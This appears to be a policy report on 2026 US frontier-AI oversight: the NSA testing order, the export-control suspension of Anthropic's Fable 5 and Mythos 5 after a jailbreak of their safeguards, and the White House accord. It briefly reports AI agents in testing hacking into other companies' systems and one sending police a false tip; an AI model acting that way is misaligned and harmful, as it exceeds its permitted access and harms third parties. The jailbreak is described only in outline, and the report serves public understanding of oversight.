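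The order counts back from a model's release to partners, which may come weeks or months before its public release, though news reports often describe this as access before public release. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public.

Under section 3(b)(iii), developers can "collaborate" with the government to choose who gets early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. In section 2, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore wants to know which models are good at hacking partly so that defenders can use them.

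Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 to impose one, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department reportedly used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

Trump cited only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as his authority. He didn't need a particular statute, because the order's commands apply only to officials.

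### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a developer plans to give a new closed model to some banks and electricity companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. This example uses invented dates and findings, but the developer's choices follow from the order.

| Date | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered. | Yes, it doesn't have to ask. |
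| 25 January | The NSA finds that the model passes the threshold. | The developer could have withheld the model. It can't insist on seeing the test. |
| 30 January | Government evaluators get access for 30 days. | Yes, or it can offer a shorter period. |
| 15 February | Evaluators find that the model can take over a common type of industrial control system. | It can ignore the finding. |
| 20 February | The developer and officials agree on a list of partners. | Yes, it can choose partners by itself. |
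| 1 March | The banks and electricity companies get the model. | It needs no approval. |
| 1 April | The developer releases the model to the public. | It needs no approval. |

A developer that declines at the first step never learns whether its model is covered. A developer that goes ahead can still stop at any later point without breaking the order. The order doesn't require the evaluators to tell the developer what they found on 15 February, though it would make little sense not to. They could also warn the makers of the control system through the clearinghouse that Trump told the Treasury to set up, which coordinates patches for software vulnerabilities.

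Thirty days is short for a test of this kind, but still probably better than the limited access AISI had in 2024.

### How it differs from the 2023 duty

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | A classified threshold of cyber capability |
| When a developer can tell whether it applies | Before training | After the government has assessed the model |
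| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, until NIST wrote its guidance | Hacking |
| Lead agency | Commerce, through BIS | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| What the government gets | The developer's own account of its training, security and test results | The model |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential answers | Classified benchmark and threshold, unpublished framework |
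| Compulsion | A legal duty, with a fine or prison for wilful refusal | None |

The 2026 trigger can cover a model that is good at hacking even if its training run was fairly small, but it gives no early warning of training. It also leaves more to the developer, who can stay out of the system by not asking, which wasn't possible under Biden's.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety to security concerns such as cyberattacks. It warns that the order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and the service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have.

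### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting.

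The White House decided not to publish the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework limits which employees can use a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices take part in the review.

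They also said that the government had encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That should avoid the trouble AISI had with its early version of o1. But the later the government sees a model, the less time the developer has to fix what the testers find.

The framework reportedly excludes all open models. This is odd, because testing before release matters more when a model's weights can't be withdrawn afterward. The exclusion may matter little for now, because the open-weight models CAISI assessed in July were Chinese, and their developers would have been very unlikely to submit them to the NSA. It would be much harder to defend if an American company released an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones.

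It's hard to tell which companies have joined. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part in the process, but attending a meeting about the framework doesn't commit a company to handing over a model. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that his agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he named no companies and didn't say whether the early access had begun.

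The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that companies do not have to disclose whether they take part. CBS also reported a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. This is the clearest public sign that anyone has used the process, though it doesn't show whether the NSA designated the model as covered. As of early November, there was no sign that the government had released the text, listed the participants or named a covered model.

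### Should the NSA both set the standard and apply it?

The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, and the NSA probably also decides which models meet that standard. A developer that disagrees can't examine the threshold or the tests, and the order creates no right of appeal. The NSA also has its own interests. It hacks foreign targets, so it might want to use a flaw that a model finds rather than have it patched. It's also a customer, and Kosiba presented access to models partly as a way for the agency to adopt better technology.

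There are good reasons to give the NSA the job anyway, including its knowledge of real attacks and the value of keeping the tests secret from developers. A designation has no legal consequences under the order, so an appeal would matter less than in a licensing system. The order requires consultation, limits on how the government uses a model, and protection against insiders, but outsiders have to trust that these safeguards work. An inspector outside the NSA with the right clearance could check them without revealing the tests.

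The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems would create a tempting target for attackers.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The White House has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a covered model early can fix its software before attackers have anything similar, while a rival that the government and the developer do not choose has to wait. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to a framework in which the public would not learn the evaluation criteria, the partners or the participating companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar complaint from critics, that the government may be quietly deciding which developers get a head start in the AI race.

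Secrecy is easy to justify for the benchmark, but much harder for the partner criteria. Publishing a rule such as "operators of electricity grids come first" would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Officials could publish the criteria and still withhold the partners' names if they were concerned that a list would show attackers which organisations have access to a powerful model.

Juan Londoño, a Cato policy analyst, said that government involvement in choosing partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. For example, an official could object to every partner that a disfavoured developer proposes, or be slow to agree to any.

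Formally, a developer can ignore the official and choose its own partners, but this is less attractive for a company that sells to the government or fears an export-control directive. TechTarget doubts whether the system will be voluntary in practice for federal vendors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" and describes it in its full title as having "mandatory implications". The Next Web calls it "a de facto gating mechanism".

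No public evidence shows that officials have used partner selection to punish a company. But Londoño's concern is reasonable, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Officials seem to have influenced who gets early access. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British government's testing institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro, according to its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

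The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access to that model. It isn't clear whether the company was following the government's wishes or its own judgement, or whether the request was part of the framework. If Politico's account is right, though, the administration expects to be the first to test every new frontier model, whether or not the NSA has designated it, which is broader than anything the order provides for.

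The request may also make testing less thorough. If British testers must wait for a model until the American testers have finished, they have less time before release to find problems the Americans may have missed.

### Is hacking the only danger that counts?

The order's threshold measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it gave real help to someone making a biological weapon or was unusually good at deceiving its overseers.

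The administration could answer that hacking was the immediate danger. Mythos Preview had already found the vulnerabilities, and defenders needed time to patch them. CAISI can test for biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements. The order also doesn't forbid evaluators from looking for other dangers once they have a covered model, and the definition Axios reported refers to national security risks in general.

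This answer works fairly well for the leading general-purpose models, since a model that is very good at hacking is often strong in other fields too and will probably pass the threshold. It works badly for specialised models, because a biological model that can't write an exploit would never qualify, however dangerous it was, so its developer would have to approach CAISI on its own initiative.

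## How did the government take a released model offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department used its power over exports, which the June order on testing had not changed. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed that order, Commerce told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

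### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations the company's strongest models so they can secure important software.

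Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though the British testers had made some progress towards one. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. No law required that approval, and the claim comes from one unnamed source.

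A partner then told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report on the workaround. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously enough. Officials had reportedly heard that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to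 take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. The source said the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts come from interested parties, but in both, officials made a request before issuing an order. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company disabled the two models that night. Its other models stayed online.

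### How serious was the flaw?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic called the findings minor. It said on 12 June that they consisted of a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a vulnerability. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia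 and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government has made public, but it comes from a company testing its own product. It is good evidence that the findings in Amazon's report would have given attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what a more determined user could have got from Fable 5 with the same jailbreak. Anthropic says such a user would have got very little, because the jailbreak produced only borderline behaviour that the company's safeguards block as a precaution. Outsiders can't check this without Amazon's report.

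Anthropic had also given the government reasons to worry. It had held back Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking abilities, and presented Fable 5's safeguards as the reason the public could safely use a model of that class. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand".

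### What the letter required

The Commerce Department did not publish the directive, so the first commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* wrongly suggested a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the directive on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the legal grounds are now known, but the reasoning behind them is still mostly inference. Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, but did not explain what those services would do with them. The link between the directive and the jailbreak comes from Anthropic.

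Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

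The letter could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in America as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covered Anthropic engineers on work visas, so the company could not let them use the models, even to fix the flaw. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, so a developer able to verify its users' nationality could have kept the service running for them.

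Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

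Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Both are far heavier than the penalties for refusing to answer Biden's survey.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He said it had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on is-informed letters. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the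 Commerce Department that assesses models.

### Was using the model an export?

When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS did not have that power yet, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

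The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the same difficulty in the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy some of Fable 5's abilities. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the rule.

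Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If hacking software is a controlled item, some of the model's answers could be technology, and sending them to a foreigner would clearly be a release. That would justify controlling those answers. A ban on all foreign use would also require the government to show that Fable 5's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter controlled the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

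The letter's breadth is harder to defend than its purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But section 744.22 concerns specific countries, and the firm calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". The government could answer that a Russian officer can pose as a customer from anywhere, which is a reasonable argument for strict identity checks but not for making Anthropic's British or Canadian engineers stop using the model.

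The first ground may also have a procedural problem. Section 4817 provides for controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. It isn't clear that officials had ever put AI models like these through that process.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The case was difficult because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated, and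 there is no sign that it sued.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main term, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

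| Date | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public, with a stricter classifier | A set of US organisations, with expansion under discussion |

The law did not require the coordination described in the last entry of the table. No one needed a licence for Mythos 5 after 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving more Glasswing partners access.

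Anthropic and CAISI both ran tests before the controls ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said BIS also evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users.

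CAISI has not published these tests. Three days before the first letter, officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports. So it is unclear how long its staff had for testing, which attacks they tried, or whether they agree with Anthropic's summary. If they did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too, the case for taking the model offline looks weak.

### What Anthropic undertook

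Lutnick tied lifting the licence requirement to three commitments from Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would search for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for both its existing models and later ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

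Anthropic described its plans for future models in more detail. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will:

- give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes so that they can test them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
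- help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would give, or promise to wait for a result. Early access was already part of its 2024 agreement with AISI. The bigger change in 2026 was that Commerce could now respond to a broken promise with a licence requirement, backed by criminal penalties. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

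The arrangement seems to have satisfied the administration. In September, Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which are both part of the White House. According to Hiru News, a source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

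OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners, and that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The administration dropped the limits in early July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

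The request apparently had no legal force. Neither White House office has the power to license or block a model, and there has been no report of an is-informed letter to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. When the limits ended, a White House official told Axios that the government had not given a "green light", since OpenAI did not need one.

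But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, and it could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused. The 30-day testing framework under Trump's order did not exist yet, so OpenAI could not cite a published limit on the government's review.

### Was this release approval under another name?

Trump's order of 2 June states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Critics said Commerce had introduced licensing anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that a developer now needs "the government's permission" to release a frontier model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for bypassing its own order and using the "least answerable instrument it had".

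Defenders of the directive can reply that it was a single use of an older power, which the order's disclaimer did not affect. Sacks presented the control as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. The directive came after the release, and Commerce withdrew it within three weeks.

The reply is legally right about the order, though the directive still needed a valid basis in export law. But the critics' account more accurately describes what happened that summer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick himself said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials then approved OpenAI's early customers one at a time. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS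 had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

This was still looser than a licensing system, in which every developer has to apply and can see the standard it must meet. Officials intervened against two companies, and a third might have released a similar model without hearing from them. Critics often complain about this unpredictability. Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, and Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the export control. The government made a similar request to OpenAI two weeks later, which is some evidence against that explanation, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

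Is-informed letters are private, so it is hard to know whether the directive was a one-off. It became public because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader public rules. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write a rule here by identifying the technical features that worry the government and publishing a control on any model that has them, using a temporary category already in the export regulations. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence. Anthropic has asked for something stronger, a statutory process in which the government can block unsafe models under clear and fair rules.

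## What did the September 2026 White House accord add?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on developers to slow the pace of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, as the Hindustan Times reported.

Trump blamed "negative forces" for such worries. But on 29 September he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the companies promise to check their own models and let outsiders assess those checks. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models,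 did not sign.

### Four layers of checks

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's main terms. Each company promised internal controls to monitor, "during training and deployment", what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls must cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".

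The promise about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. Including training improves on the July 2023 commitments, which concerned major public releases, because an agent can do damage long before its release. But each company still decides which tests to run, how often, and what result would make it stop training or delay a release. The specific promise about unintended behaviour also covers only hacking and access. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which an agent could do without hacking anything.

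Each company also promised to "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed. The accord doesn't specify the team's powers, so the team may be able to halt a training run or may have to persuade executives who want to continue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, a team that can only give advice isn't enough.

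The third promise was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether the controls were "operating as intended". Under this wording, the auditor judges the controls against the company's own intentions. If a developer intended to test for chemical weapons risks once a year and did so, the auditor could give it a clean report even if the tests should have been far more frequent.

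The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This may lead to a common standard, but the companies will write it themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also does not specify who chooses the auditor, how often audits take place or how much the auditor can see. According to the Associated Press, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

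Even a diligent auditor with full access would find this work difficult, because there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. An auditor looking for unauthorised access would have to examine every step the agent took.

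Finally, each company promised to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and outside assessors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems. This may be the accord's most useful addition, because it lets safety staff reach the board without going through executives, and directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

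The accord also names only the committee as a recipient of the results. None of the four layers requires companies to tell the government or the public what the auditor found. By contrast, the July 2023 signatories had promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations.

Suppose an agent that one of the six companies is training breaks into a hospital's network. Under the accord, the company's controls should detect the break-in, the internal team should make sure someone fixes the weakness, the auditor should examine why the controls failed, and the board committee should get a report. The company could do all of this without telling the hospital or CAISSI, though it might still have to report the incident under other laws. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state lawmaking on critical incident reports.

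### What does "morally binding" mean?

The accord is legally a voluntary pledge, even with Trump's signature. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", according to Basu, but it sets no penalty, deadline or duty to report to the government, and it doesn't assign any agency to monitor the companies. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor implementation.

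The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors, Illinois has legislated for safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles. California's process could help settle who is qualified to audit a developer, a question the accord leaves open.

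Complying with the accord may also expose the companies to lawsuits. Crowell & Moring warn that the regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The risk is probably small if the companies agree on how to log an agent's actions, but it would be larger if they agreed to delay every model with a certain dangerous capability, although that might improve safety more.

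### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive business practices. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't need a statute on AI testing to use this power.

The FTC has used this power before to hold companies to voluntary frameworks. In 2011 it accused Google of privacy violations that included misrepresenting its compliance with the Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. Google settled and agreed to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but a similar settlement could require an AI developer to undergo the outside checks it had promised.

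The FTC's easiest case would be against a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor. A case about weak controls would be much harder, because "robust" has no agreed meaning. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, may help show this. He wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology.

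Crowell & Moring says the FTC, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. State attorneys general can bring deception cases under their own consumer laws. Investors may have a claim if a company misleads them about its audits, which matters for Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed.

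It is less certain that the FTC would want to bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that Trump set up after the accord, and the administration's policy is to trust the companies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In his post, quoted in the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he said the Force followed the accord, in which the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People". The Force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, but it has no known power to compel developers to act.

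Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He is a corporate lawyer who ran the SEC in Trump's first term. The Force has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who has publicly defended its ban on Anthropic;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI. Clayton's appointment may instead strengthen the intelligence agencies. These agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington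 Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

The White House had not released detailed information about the Force when reporters obtained its charter. The charter covers risks to biosecurity, the water supply, finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that it leaves industry primarily responsible for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response using its existing powers.

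The charter could lead to something more binding, because it says the Force may consider a law requiring AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* adds that the Force may consider automated alerts. Such a law would close the gap in the hospital example, at least for the government. It would also restore the compulsory reporting that Trump ended in January 2025, but for incidents instead of training runs and test results.

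The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force could continue after that, or an agency could take over its work.

By early November the administration had created more bodies and requested another report, but had not announced any way of checking compliance with the accord. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on risks. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton. It will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters,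 according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or was mainly public relations. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plans before the announcement.

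### Should the companies police themselves?

The administration's main argument is that responsibility belongs with model developers. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Developers know their systems best and can change their controls in a day, whereas BIS failed to finish a reporting rule in the four months before Trump took office. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned," arguing that companies also have a commercial reason to be careful.

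Clayton argued to the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries. Trump told the executives, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead."

Critics object that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are keeping their promises. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that letting the labs police their own models weakens independent checks. He said decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing actually plays if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

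The argument from expertise is strong for the internal controls, because only the developer can watch a training run as it happens, but weaker for the audit, which is meant to let someone else check the developer. Crowell & Moring note that many developers had internal safety teams before the accord, yet the summer's break-ins still happened. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic reported the incidents publicly.

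The competition argument works better against a slow licensing system than against stronger audits. The companies have already agreed to pay for auditors, and publishing a summary of the findings would hardly delay a model. The summary could leave out details that would help attackers.

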